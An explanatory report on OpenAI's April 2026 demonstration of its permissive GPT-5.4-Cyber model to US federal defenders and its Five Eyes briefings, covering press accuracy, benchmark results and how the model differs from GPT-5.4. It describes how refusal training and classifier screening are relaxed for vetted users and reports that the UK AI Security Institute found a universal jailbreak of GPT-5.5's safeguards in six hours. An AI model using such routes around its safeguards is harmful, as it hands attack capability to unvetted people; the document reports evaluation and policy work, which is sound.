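# OpenAI's April 2026 Washington demonstration of GPT-5.4-Cyber and its briefings to the Five Eyes governments

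## Background: AI models that find software flaws, and the two weeks before the demonstration

On 21 April 2026 OpenAI demonstrated a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber in Washington to about 50 people who defend US federal computer networks. The model is a version of GPT-5.4, the company's flagship at the time, trained to refuse fewer security requests. OpenAI gave access only to users who passed its vetting. The next day Axios reported in *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) that the company was also starting to brief the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. OpenAI aimed to get those governments vetted and signed up. The model can help them protect their systems, but it could also help attackers break into them.

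### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

All large programs contain mistakes, most of which do little harm. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. The glossary entry *vulnerability* from NIST, the US standards institute, also includes weaknesses in an organization's security procedures and internal controls. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability.

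OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for being hard to attack, provides an example of all three. For 27 years, its code for tracking which parts of a transmission have arrived contained an error. An attacker anywhere on the internet could connect to an OpenBSD machine and crash it by sending a suitably malformed message. The error is the vulnerability, the malformed message is the exploit, and the correction that OpenBSD's maintainers made in 2026 is the patch. An AI model found the error, as Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, describe in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026).

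Security specialists distinguish a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, from an N-day, a publicly known flaw that has a patch but remains open on machines where nobody has installed it. Carlini and colleagues argue that N-days are in some ways more dangerous, because the patch is itself "a roadmap to the bug". Anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what the maintainers changed. Once the patch is public, defenders need to install it before an attacker can turn that comparison into a working exploit.

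New Zealand's NCSC, the country's cyber security agency, warns that AI models leave organizations less time to patch newly published flaws. Two months after the Washington event, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), signed by the agency heads, gave the same warning and singled out operational systems with long update cycles. Governments have many such systems. Axios noted that many US agencies struggle with old software that is hard to secure and patch, and that AI tools could help them find severe flaws sooner. The agencies would still have to install the patches, which may well take them longer than finding the flaws.

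### Why one model serves both sides

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes vulnerability discovery, which means locating a weakness, from exploit development, which means working out the inputs that use the weakness to cause a crash or take control of the machine. An attacker needs both skills. A defender needs the first, so it would be convenient if a developer could train a model only to discover flaws.

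Writing exploits is useful to defenders too, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real and gives some idea of how bad it is. Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw in another operating system, FreeBSD, that looked harmless in the code because a standard protection should have blocked any attack. The protection turned out not to apply at that spot, which became clear only when the model built an exploit. Anthropic didn't set out to teach its model to attack. According to the same team, the ability came with general progress in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and the improvements that made the model better at patching flaws also made it better at exploiting them.

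The ability to find software flaws is dual-use, meaning it is useful for both defense and attack, and this makes individual requests hard to judge. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer about to fix a product or from a thief who has obtained someone else's code. Because refusing such requests hinders the programmer and answering them all helps the thief, OpenAI decided to consider who was asking as well as what they asked for. Its offer to governments grew out of this approach.

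Whether attackers or defenders gain more from such models is still in dispute. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to come out ahead eventually, by analogy with fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until something breaks. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people feared when they first came into wide use, but they are now a standard part of how developers secure open-source code. Carlini and colleagues concede that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if AI companies release models carelessly. The analogy has some force, but it comes from a company with such a model to sell, and it doesn't indicate how long attackers would keep that advantage. Discovery was already far ahead of repair when they wrote their post: more than 99% of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic's model had found were still unpatched. This was partly because the search had been running for only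 a few weeks, and partly a deliberate delay while human reviewers checked the serious reports before sending them on.

### The Five Eyes and their cyber agencies

The Five Eyes partnership grew out of an agreement that Britain and the United States signed in March 1946 to share signals intelligence, which is intelligence from intercepted communications. Canada joined in 1948 and Australia and New Zealand in 1956, according to NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010). The agreement stayed secret for decades. ASD's *Intelligence partnerships* (2022) recounts that no Australian prime minister saw it until Gough Whitlam insisted in 1973.

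The core members are therefore five signals intelligence agencies. Each country also has a civilian cyber defense body, which warns companies and public services about threats and helps them respond to attacks. These bodies are the most likely users of a model like GPT-5.4-Cyber, although Axios named only the countries that OpenAI was briefing and did not name any agencies.

| Country | Civilian cyber defense | Signals intelligence |
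|---|---|---|
| United States | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | National Security Agency (NSA) |
| United Kingdom | National Cyber Security Centre | Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) |
| Canada | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Communications Security Establishment (CSE) |
| Australia | Australian Cyber Security Centre | Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) |
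| New Zealand | National Cyber Security Centre | Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB) |

In every country but the United States, the body in the middle column is part of the agency to its right. In the United States, CISA belongs to the Department of Homeland Security and the NSA to the Department of Defense. The NSA also has its own cyber security directorate, whose head signed the June statement alongside the head of CISA. The ties between cyber defense and intelligence agencies create a problem for a company that wants to equip only defenders. A bank that applies for access has one plausible use for the model, which is defending its own systems. The British or Australian cyber center also has a defensive use for it, but its parent organization collects foreign intelligence, and an intelligence service can gain more from a flaw in a foreign government's software if the flaw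 stays unpatched.

### From February to 14 April 2026

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and began Trusted Access for Cyber, its program for giving verified defenders models with fewer refusals. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called GPT-5.3-Codex the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity on its Preparedness Framework, its internal scheme for rating dangerous capabilities. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate an attack but was taking precautions, including automated monitors for suspicious activity. It expected these precautions to get in the way of some honest security workers, and Trusted Access was meant to give them a way around these restrictions. The program began as a pilot, with identity checks for individuals and a separate invitation-only track for teams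 that wanted still more permissive models.

Two months later, on 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it had decided not to put on general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had by then found serious flaws by the thousand, and that all the major operating systems and browsers had some. Under the project of the same name, selected organizations could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own and in open-source software, with up to $100 million in usage credits from Anthropic.

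Press reports usually put the number of those organizations at about 40. Anthropic's announcement names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and adds a group of more than 40 others. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which Anthropic published in June, refers to roughly 50 initial partners, so the figure of 40 probably leaves out the 11 named partners. At least two recipients were in the federal government, according to Axios. The NSA was testing the model by 22 April, even though the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a quarrel over AI safeguards.

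The evidence that Mythos Preview was an advance is better for exploiting software flaws than for finding them. Carlini's team had earlier asked Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When the team repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it got 181 working exploits. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, found a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. In June, Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure exploit development, and estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

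Epoch AI was less sure about discovery. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 notable organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also brought a lot of new money to the search, and older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily audited piece of networking software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. If older models were already good at discovery, defenders outside Glasswing were better off than the announcement suggested, and a permissive version of an existing model could be useful.

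OpenAI had such a version nearly ready. On 9 April, two days after the Mythos announcement, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited a source who said the company was finalizing a cybersecurity product for a small set of partners. OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber on 14 April. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced new tiers for Trusted Access and reserved the model for customers in the highest ones. The company planned to extend the whole program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Reporters took the release as a reply to Anthropic. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber program*, OpenAI officials avoided comparing the two models and pointed out that they had announced Trusted Access months earlier.

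OpenAI set out a different approach to access. It wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and it wanted to use objective identity checks to decide who qualified. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers". But the software developer Simon Willison wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that anyone who wanted the best model still had to fill in a further application, which did not feel very different from Glasswing. He had a point that week, because OpenAI planned to give thousands of users existing models with fewer obstacles, while GPT-5.4-Cyber itself went first to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers. Anthropic's figure of 40 organizations and OpenAI's figure of thousands of users are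 therefore not comparable.

OpenAI told reporters on 14 April that it was not currently offering GPT-5.4-Cyber to US government agencies, Axios reported in *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. The company said that discussions were under way and that it would decide on access through its internal governance and safety reviews.

Two days later OpenAI made a partial exception. Its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), dated 16 April, named 17 organizations that had signed up to support the program, all of them businesses and most of them banks or technology firms. Five were also among the 11 outside partners that Anthropic had named for Glasswing. The post also disclosed that OpenAI had given the model to two government bodies that test AI models, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK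 AISI). They had it to evaluate its abilities and safeguards, not to defend networks.

The Washington event took place on 21 April. Within a week OpenAI had gone from not offering the model to US agencies to demonstrating it to their staff. A source told Axios that government applicants were going through the same vetting as commercial customers. Perhaps the internal reviews moved fast, or perhaps the talks were already well along on 14 April and the company was not ready to say so. The second explanation seems slightly more likely, because Axios also reported that OpenAI had been briefing federal agencies, state governments and Five Eyes allies "over the past week", which puts the first of those briefings within a day or two of the statement to reporters.

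## What happened in Washington on 21 April 2026, and how it is known

Almost all public knowledge of the Washington event comes from one article, an Axios exclusive published the next day. The reporter was Sam Sabin, according to a news aggregator's entry for the story, *OpenAI has been briefing US federal agencies*. Other outlets repeated the article, some with mistakes. OpenAI later made statements consistent with parts of it.

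### The event and the speakers

Axios reported that OpenAI held an event in Washington on Tuesday 21 April, where it demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber to about 50 cyber defense practitioners from across the federal government. Some came from national security agencies, and most oversee day-to-day cyber tasks. OpenAI was therefore probably addressing people who would use the model or supervise its users, more than agency heads or purchasing officials. The phrase "national security agencies" doesn't establish that the NSA attended, although Axios also reported in the same article that the NSA was testing Anthropic's model.

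Two OpenAI executives spoke. Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, defended how the company releases its models, which Axios called a dual-track approach. OpenAI makes one version widely available with strong safeguards and gives a more permissive one to defenders in Trusted Access for Cyber. Lehane said this would let more companies, such as local water utilities, use advanced AI tools. He was presumably making an implicit comparison with Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

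Axios paraphrased the remark in one sentence, so it is unclear which version Lehane expected a water utility to use. A small utility would probably struggle with the permissive version. About a week later, OpenAI acknowledged in its policy plan *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) that many smaller hospitals, school districts and water utilities "lack the capacity to operate frontier cyber models directly". It proposed to reach them through intermediaries such as security vendors, firms that manage security for other organizations, and programs that CISA supports. Lehane's claim is more convincing if "access" includes help from someone else who has the model.

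Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, told the audience that the company hoped to work with government departments to prioritize the most crucial uses. Baker also wanted to build channels for sharing threat intelligence (information about attackers and their methods) across sectors. Axios did not report that any department had agreed to either.

Baker signed the plan that followed, which describes both ideas in more detail. OpenAI wanted the government to help identify the federal missions, infrastructure sectors and local systems where its models could do the most for defense. It also said that shared intelligence about attackers' tools and their ways of getting around safeguards would help it detect misuse earlier and adjust its own protections. An agency that joined such a channel would be supplying OpenAI with information as well as using its model. The plan closely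 matches the reported remarks, which is fairly good evidence that Axios summarized Baker correctly.

### How Axios supports its claims

Axios stated most of its description of the event as fact, without saying how it knew. It attributed one claim to "a source familiar", the usual phrase for an anonymous person with knowledge of a matter. For two other claims, both about briefings, it used the phrase "Axios has learned", which means that it obtained the information itself but doesn't show who provided it or how many people confirmed it.

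| Claim | Attribution in the Axios article |
|---|---|
| OpenAI demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber in Washington to about 50 federal practitioners | None |
| Most of those present oversee daily cyber work, and some came from national security agencies | None |
| Lehane and Baker made the remarks described above | Named speakers, in paraphrase |
| OpenAI is working with state governments to get them access | None |
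| Government applicants go through the same vetting as commercial customers | "A source familiar" |
| OpenAI has been briefing federal agencies, state governments and Five Eyes allies over the past week | "Axios has learned" |
| Briefings meant to bring Five Eyes members into the program are beginning this week | "Axios has learned" |

The claims about the event itself are the most reliable, because Axios stated them as fact and the roughly 50 federal employees reported to have attended could easily have contradicted them. It is less clear how Axios learned what the executives said. The article doesn't say that Sabin attended, and the account could have come from a guest or from OpenAI.

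The article's information seems most likely to have come from OpenAI or somebody close to it. The article conveys the company's message in some detail but includes no comment from any agency and no guest's opinion of the model. This is little reason to doubt the date or the rough size of the audience, but more reason to doubt the claim about vetting, since OpenAI had an interest in showing that it held governments to the same standard as everyone else.

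Later reporting gives some support for the wider outreach. In Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026), published on 28 April, a congressional aide said OpenAI and Anthropic had separately given classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on Thursday 23 April. Topics included the new models and what they meant for critical infrastructure. OpenAI said it had held several such briefings with House and Senate committees that week, and another with the White House.

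The company therefore confirmed on the record that it was talking to the US government about its cyber models in the days around the event. Its policy plan also credits conversations with experts in federal and state government, which fits Axios's report of briefings at both levels. But neither statement mentions the 21 April demonstration or a briefing for a foreign government. OpenAI said nothing on the record that month to support the Five Eyes claims.

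### Reuters' account

Reuters relayed the Axios report the same day. Palyekar and Singh (2026), in *OpenAI briefs US agencies, Five Eyes on new cybersecurity product, Axios reports*, attributed the details of the briefings, the Washington event and the effort to sign up Five Eyes members to Axios. They noted that Reuters could not independently verify the report and that OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. This does not suggest that Reuters found anything wrong with the report, but it does mean that the two articles count as one source.

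The Reuters story is also shorter. Palyekar and Singh left out Lehane, Baker and the anonymous source on vetting, and added background from the agency's earlier coverage. Their sentence about the model's limited release to vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers is nearly identical to one in the launch-day story, Babu's *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.4-Cyber a week after rival's announcement of AI model* (2026).

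Palyekar and Singh added that cybersecurity had become "a key battleground for AI labs" such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models can both create security risks and help defend against them. They wrote that this had attracted interest from governments and businesses, but gave no figures for that interest and named no government that had bought anything.

On 12 May, Reuters published its own reporting on OpenAI's offers abroad, with officials speaking on the record (Sandle, 2026, *OpenAI gives European companies access to its latest models to bolster resilience*). It reported that Deutsche Telekom, the Spanish bank BBVA and dozens of other European companies were getting newer OpenAI models, including GPT-5.5-Cyber. The European Commission said that OpenAI had offered it open access to cybersecurity features, and that Anthropic had not been as forthcoming. George Osborne, a former British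 finance minister who runs the "OpenAI for Countries" initiative, had written to the Commission to explain the offer.

On 29 May Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, told reporters that some Japanese financial institutions had received GPT-5.5 to help prevent cyberattacks. She had just met Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. *OpenAI gives Japan banks access to latest model, Japan's finance minister says* (Kihara, 2026) reports that the decision followed negotiations between the Japanese and US governments. Katayama expected the Japanese government and financial institutions to get Anthropic's Mythos too.

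Neither story confirms the April briefings, because both concern later models and neither Japan nor the European Union belongs to the Five Eyes. They also don't describe a sale to a government, since the users were companies and the Commission had received only an offer. The Commission's comparison does support the remark about a battleground. If the US government helped decide what Japanese banks could use, it may also have had a part in OpenAI's approach to Britain or Australia, though Axios wrote nothing about that in April.

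### What Axios reported about the Five Eyes

Axios gave two accounts of when the Five Eyes briefings began, and they are hard to reconcile. It opened its article by reporting that OpenAI had been briefing federal agencies, state governments and Five Eyes allies on the model's capabilities "over the past week". Further down, it wrote that the company "is starting briefings with Five Eyes members this week".

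Counting back from Wednesday 22 April, "the past week" began around 15 April, while "this week" began on Monday 20 April. Both statements are true if OpenAI held its first allied briefing on the Monday or Tuesday. The opening sentence would then group three audiences under one time phrase, although the American ones were briefed before the allies. OpenAI may instead have held general briefings on the model first and then a new round to enroll the allies, but this seems less likely because Axios doesn't mention two rounds. If the first explanation is right, any briefings before 20 April were for US officials, and the allies had had at most three days of contact when the article came out.

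Axios reported that these briefings were meant to get members "vetted and signed up to access the model", which implies that they had not yet been admitted. It did not name any member that had applied. Quick admission was unlikely, since Axios had reported at the launch that OpenAI expected onboarding to take time while it reviewed and verified users. Axios described the audience at the Washington event as federal and did not report that allied officials attended. The UK AISI already had the model, as OpenAI had disclosed on 16 April, but only for testing.

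OpenAI's public language was more cautious than "signed up". The plan that Baker signed said the company intended to expand Trusted Access "over time" with "trusted democratic allies and partners", and did not name the Five Eyes. By late June OpenAI was claiming partnerships with Australia and Canada, among others, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026), and in November it published *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. These later dealings make the April briefings easier to believe, but they don't show which allies OpenAI had spoken to by 22 April.

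### How other outlets changed the story

The most serious mistake was placing allied officials at Tuesday's event. *OpenAI Briefs Governments On New Cyber AI Model Amid Anthropic Claude Rivalry*, an article on the financial news site Benzinga, reported that OpenAI had met 50 practitioners from federal agencies, state governments and Five Eyes allies. Axios had not described a multinational meeting. Benzinga had apparently combined Axios's list of everyone OpenAI had briefed over the past week with its headcount for Tuesday's event.

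In a video version from Benzinga, the narrator went further and said that OpenAI would also offer the model "through an intelligence-sharing partnership" with the four other Five Eyes countries. Axios had mentioned the partnership only to explain who the Five Eyes are, but the video presented it as a means of distribution, which suggested that the countries' intelligence services would share the model among themselves. The caption added that the release "follows" such a partnership, which suggested a new agreement, although the partnership dates from 1946. The video also placed the launch at an event in Washington the week before, apparently confusing it with the later demonstration.

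Other retellings identified the audience correctly but exaggerated how far the process had gone. SigmaLive's *OpenAI briefs US agencies on AI cyber model* described OpenAI's contacts with the allies as "early onboarding efforts" and said the company was already offering the model to selected government users after vetting. Axios had written only that government applicants were going through vetting. SigmaLive also reported that OpenAI officials at the event had talked about finding flaws faster in systems with legacy infrastructure. The remark about legacy systems was Axios' own, from the end of its article, and SigmaLive seems to have combined it with Lehane's point about reaching more organizations.

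The Jerusalem Post correctly described the guests as federal and the Five Eyes briefings as a step toward admission. But it called the restricted version "more permissive and advanced", while Axios had written only that it was more cyber-permissive. A model that refuses less is not necessarily more capable. The newspaper also called the vetting "rigorous", which Axios had not.

Later reports attributed more to the anonymous source than Axios had. The Axios article cited this person only on how OpenAI vets applicants. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Briefing Governments on Cybersecurity Capabilities* also credited the source with the description of the people at the event. Claw Times, a website that drew on both Axios and PYMNTS, then cited the source for the briefings of state governments and the Five Eyes. Claw Times also wrote that OpenAI was releasing one version of GPT-5.4-Cyber broadly with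 standard safeguards, but the company had reserved GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted users. The aggregator's entry replaced "Axios has learned" with "Sources", although Axios had mentioned only one source and had not said how many people were behind its other claims.

On the day of the Axios report, Anthropic disclosed that it was investigating claims that a few people had gained access to Mythos through an outside vendor, PYMNTS reported. Anthropic told PYMNTS that it had found no evidence that the activity had spread beyond that vendor. OpenAI was at that time inviting governments into its own vetted-access program, which was much larger than Anthropic's.

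### What remains unreported

No outlet has named the venue or said whether the session was classified. The House committee briefings two days later were classified. If this session was unclassified, officials from national security agencies could have said little about the networks they defend or the weaknesses they worry about.

The agencies are also unnamed. The fifty people could have been a couple of officials from each of 25 agencies, or a large group from two or three. No account confirms that CISA was there, though it would be an obvious guest. There is even less information about the Five Eyes briefings. Axios gave no agency, place or exact date, and didn't say which of the four allies OpenAI had approached first.

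The biggest gap concerns the demonstration itself. Nobody has reported which tasks OpenAI showed, whether the model searched real government code or a prepared example, whether the guests could try it themselves, or what the results were. Without these details, the event provides no evidence about the model's abilities. Even a detailed account of a successful demonstration would provide little evidence of how often the model misses flaws or raises false alarms, because a company can choose a task that it knows its model will complete.

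No one has reported a contract, a price or the number of guests who later applied. Axios described OpenAI and Anthropic as still working with agencies to determine who would get access, and used similar language on 28 April, a week after the event. In the plan from about the same time, OpenAI said it would widen access for government defenders "in the coming days".

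## The model that was shown: what had been changed and what tests say about it

OpenAI made GPT-5.4-Cyber by fine-tuning GPT-5.4, which means training the finished model further on a narrower set of examples. OpenAI wrote in its launch post that the new version refuses less and "enables new capabilities for advanced defensive workflows". The post contains no test scores, and OpenAI does not appear to have published any for this model since. The evidence about what federal staff saw in Washington is therefore indirect and comes from tests of GPT-5.4 itself and later models.

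### How OpenAI makes a model more permissive

A request to the ordinary GPT-5.4 can fail in two places, the first being the model itself, which OpenAI trained to decline some requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, says the model should help with most dual-use security questions but refuse operational guidance for tasks such as creating malware, stealing credentials and chaining exploits together. The line between what a model answers and what it declines is called its refusal boundary. The model learns this boundary from training examples, so OpenAI can move it by fine-tuning on examples in which the model does work it used to decline.

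OpenAI also screens traffic outside the model, using classifiers (programs that sort text into categories). A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a slower AI model compares the answer with OpenAI's list of threats, which ranges from educational material through complex exploitation techniques to attacks on other people's systems. The result determines whether the user sees the answer. OpenAI can relax this screening for an approved account without retraining the model.

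OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), published when the company launched the next model in the series, GPT-5.5-Cyber, includes an example that shows the difference. A user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses, or a classifier blocks the request. For a user in Trusted Access for Cyber, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. When the user then asks it to use the exploit to run a harmless command on a live website, GPT-5.5 declines even for the vetted user, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber complies.

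OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives August figures that suggest how much each change matters. OpenAI measured how often its models complete advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or gaining extra privileges on a machine. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them, and only 2.0% when OpenAI removed the outside screening, as it does for approved defenders. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a fine-tuned version of the same model, completed 95.0%, so nearly all of the difference on the riskiest requests came from training.

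GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% of the same requests, and security researchers had complained that it still refused too often. OpenAI gave no figure for GPT-5.4-Cyber, but that model was an earlier attempt at the same thing, so it may well have refused many of its vetted users' requests.

### Permission and capability

A model can complete more tasks because it refuses fewer of them, without having learned anything new. OpenAI made this distinction in May, when it wrote that the first GPT-5.5-Cyber preview was "not intended to significantly increase cyber capability beyond GPT‑5.5". It had trained the preview mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every test. In June the company replaced the preview with an update that it described as both more permissive and more capable.

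It is less clear from the April announcement whether GPT-5.4-Cyber was more capable or mainly refused fewer requests. OpenAI called it a variant "trained to be cyber-permissive", but also wrote that it had fine-tuned the model "for additional cyber capabilities". Most of the change was probably in what the model would agree to do. OpenAI said this was largely true of the next model in the series, which followed three weeks later. And if OpenAI had measured a large gain in ability, it would have had good reason to publish it, because Anthropic had announced Mythos a week earlier. This is an inference, and some of the training may have improved the model at particular tasks.

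Specialized training doesn't improve everything. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into exploits, but it scored lower on a test of finding flaws and writing them up. OpenAI thinks it scored lower because the model's reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed.

OpenAI said it limited the release of GPT-5.4-Cyber because the model was more permissive. It considered its existing safeguards good enough for the broad release of its current models, and the ordinary GPT-5.4 was already generally available. Some commentary instead attributed the limited release to danger. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, said OpenAI had announced that GPT-5.4-Cyber was "so dangerous" that it would not release the model to the public.

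### Binary reverse engineering

The only new capability that OpenAI named in April was binary reverse engineering. Programmers write software as source code, which people can read. A compiler then translates it into a binary, the long series of numbers that a processor executes. The translation usually discards the programmers' comments and most of the names they chose. Reverse engineering means working back from the binary to an understanding of what the program does, typically in these steps:

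1. The analyst identifies the type of file and the processor it runs on, and checks whether anyone has compressed or scrambled the program to hinder inspection.
2. A tool called a disassembler turns the numbers into individual processor instructions. A decompiler then groups the instructions into an approximation of source code, with meaningless labels in place of the lost names.
3. The analyst works out what each part does and gives it a sensible name. This is slow work that depends on guessing from context, so a language model can save a lot of time here.
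4. The analyst follows data that comes from outside, such as a file or a network message, through the program and looks for a place where a safety check is missing.
5. To confirm a suspected flaw, the analyst runs the program in isolation and feeds it an input that should trigger the flaw.

Incident responders examine malware in much the same way, because they rarely have its source code. They want to know what the program steals and which servers it contacts.

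Government agencies can also use the technique on programs they depend on whose suppliers went out of business or never handed over the source code. Without the source code, an agency's staff can examine only the binary. Flaws are also harder to fix, because staff can't correct the source code and recompile it. They may have to alter the binary directly, filter out dangerous inputs before they reach the program, or disconnect the machine from the network. For the oldest systems, the main benefit could be knowing better which ones to replace first.

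GPT-5.4 could already do some binary reverse engineering. In one of OpenAI's simulated attacks, the model had to download a web server's binary from an internal store, reverse engineer it and use what it learned to break into the server. GPT-5.4 succeeded, while the older GPT-5.2-Codex had failed. In May, OpenAI listed binary reverse engineering among the tasks vetted users could do with the general GPT-5.5, because its classifiers would block those users less often. Part of what was new in GPT-5.4-Cyber was therefore probably permission to use an ability GPT-5.4 already had.

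### What "high" means and how GPT-5.4 scored

OpenAI rates GPT-5.4 as "high" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. It defines a high-capability model as one that removes existing bottlenecks to carrying out cyber operations at scale. The model could do this by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations.

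As with GPT-5.3-Codex, the rating is a precaution. OpenAI wrote that it could not be certain GPT-5.4 had these abilities, but could not rule them out because the model had reached the warning level on each of three tests. The next level, "critical", includes models that can develop working zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI has not put GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 at that level.

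The GPT-5.4 system card gives these results for the three tests:

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.4 | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag, professional level | Solve security puzzles to obtain a hidden piece of text | 88.23%, with 12 attempts per puzzle | Isolated skills and prepared attack paths |
| CVE-Bench | Find and exploit real flaws in web applications without seeing their source code | 86.27%, on a single attempt | Web applications only |
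| Cyber range | Carry out a complete attack on a simulated network | 73.33% (11 of 15 scenarios), with 16 attempts per scenario | No active defenders and less clutter than a real network |

Where the model had several attempts, one success counted as a pass. The capture-the-flag and cyber range scores are therefore more relevant to defenders than to attackers, because an agency can test its own network 16 times, while an intruder who fails 15 times will probably set off an alarm. OpenAI regards strong results on all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for a high rating.

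GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released a month before GPT-5.4, did better than GPT-5.4 on CVE-Bench and completed 12 of the 15 cyber range scenarios. One of the scenarios that both models failed required them to get past a network's detection rules.

Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, examined a nearly final version of GPT-5.4 before its release. The model succeeded in 88% of attempts at simulated network attacks, 73% at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 48% at evading detection. It solved 5 of 11 longer scenarios at least once, but its average success rate on them was 11%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* concluded that the model would help moderately skilled operators most, and that its performance declined when a task required a coherent plan over many steps. Irregular cautioned that the results did not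 reflect how well the model would perform in real attacks.

These tests all measure attacking skills, and none measures whether the model can write a working patch. For federal staff who defend networks, this was a large gap in the published evidence.

### Tests by CAISI and the UK AISI

OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to CAISI and the UK AISI for evaluation, but neither appears to have published any findings about it. OpenAI revised part of the GPT-5.4 system card on 24 April but added nothing about the Cyber version.

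The nearest independent evidence is the UK AISI's evaluation of GPT-5.5, a more capable general model that OpenAI released about two days after the Washington demonstration. The institute published its evaluation on 30 April, and OpenAI summarized the pre-release tests in the GPT-5.5 system card. OpenAI had given the institute both the launch version and a version that refused less, so refusals were less likely to hide what the model could do.

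The UK AISI first gave GPT-5.5 narrow tasks that each test one kind of skill. With five attempts at each expert-level task, GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% (±12.9 percentage points) and GPT-5.4 solved 71.4% (±19.8). With a single attempt, the scores were 66.7% and 52.4%, respectively. GPT-5.5 was probably better, but the margins of error overlap.

The institute also used a simulated corporate network where an attacker must complete 32 steps in sequence, moving from machine to machine. It estimated that this would take a human expert 20 hours. OpenAI's system card reports that GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* gives the institute's published results as two in ten for GPT-5.5 and three in ten for Claude Mythos Preview. The two GPT-5.5 figures may differ because the institute repeated the runs or tested a later version. With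 only ten attempts per model, even the difference between one and three successes is weak evidence about which model is better.

GPT-5.4 never completed this attack. That result and its scores on the narrow tasks are probably the best independent indication of what GPT-5.4-Cyber could do, unless fine-tuning added much more ability than OpenAI claimed. They suggest that the model shown in Washington was useful for many individual tasks but less capable than Mythos Preview of carrying out a long attack on its own.

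The simulation was also easier than a real attack on a well-run organization. The attacker started inside the network and faced no defensive software. The institute judged that GPT-5.5 might be able to attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself. The model failed a separate simulation of an industrial control system. But its performance was still improving when it reached the institute's limits on how much text it could process, so a user who let it process more might get better results.

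CAISI also tested GPT-5.5. Its experts used the launch version and switched to the less restricted one when they met a refusal. They saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex in tasks such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but GPT-5.5 outperformed earlier GPT models on a set of puzzles and a test of vulnerability discovery. OpenAI says CAISI has also tested GPT-5.5-Cyber.

The UK AISI also examined GPT-5.5's safeguards. In six hours, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that got prohibited answers to every malicious query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration error prevented the institute from checking whether the final version was secure. Anyone who can reliably jailbreak the general model gets some of what OpenAI reserves for vetted users of its restricted cyber model.

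### CyberGym and the June scores

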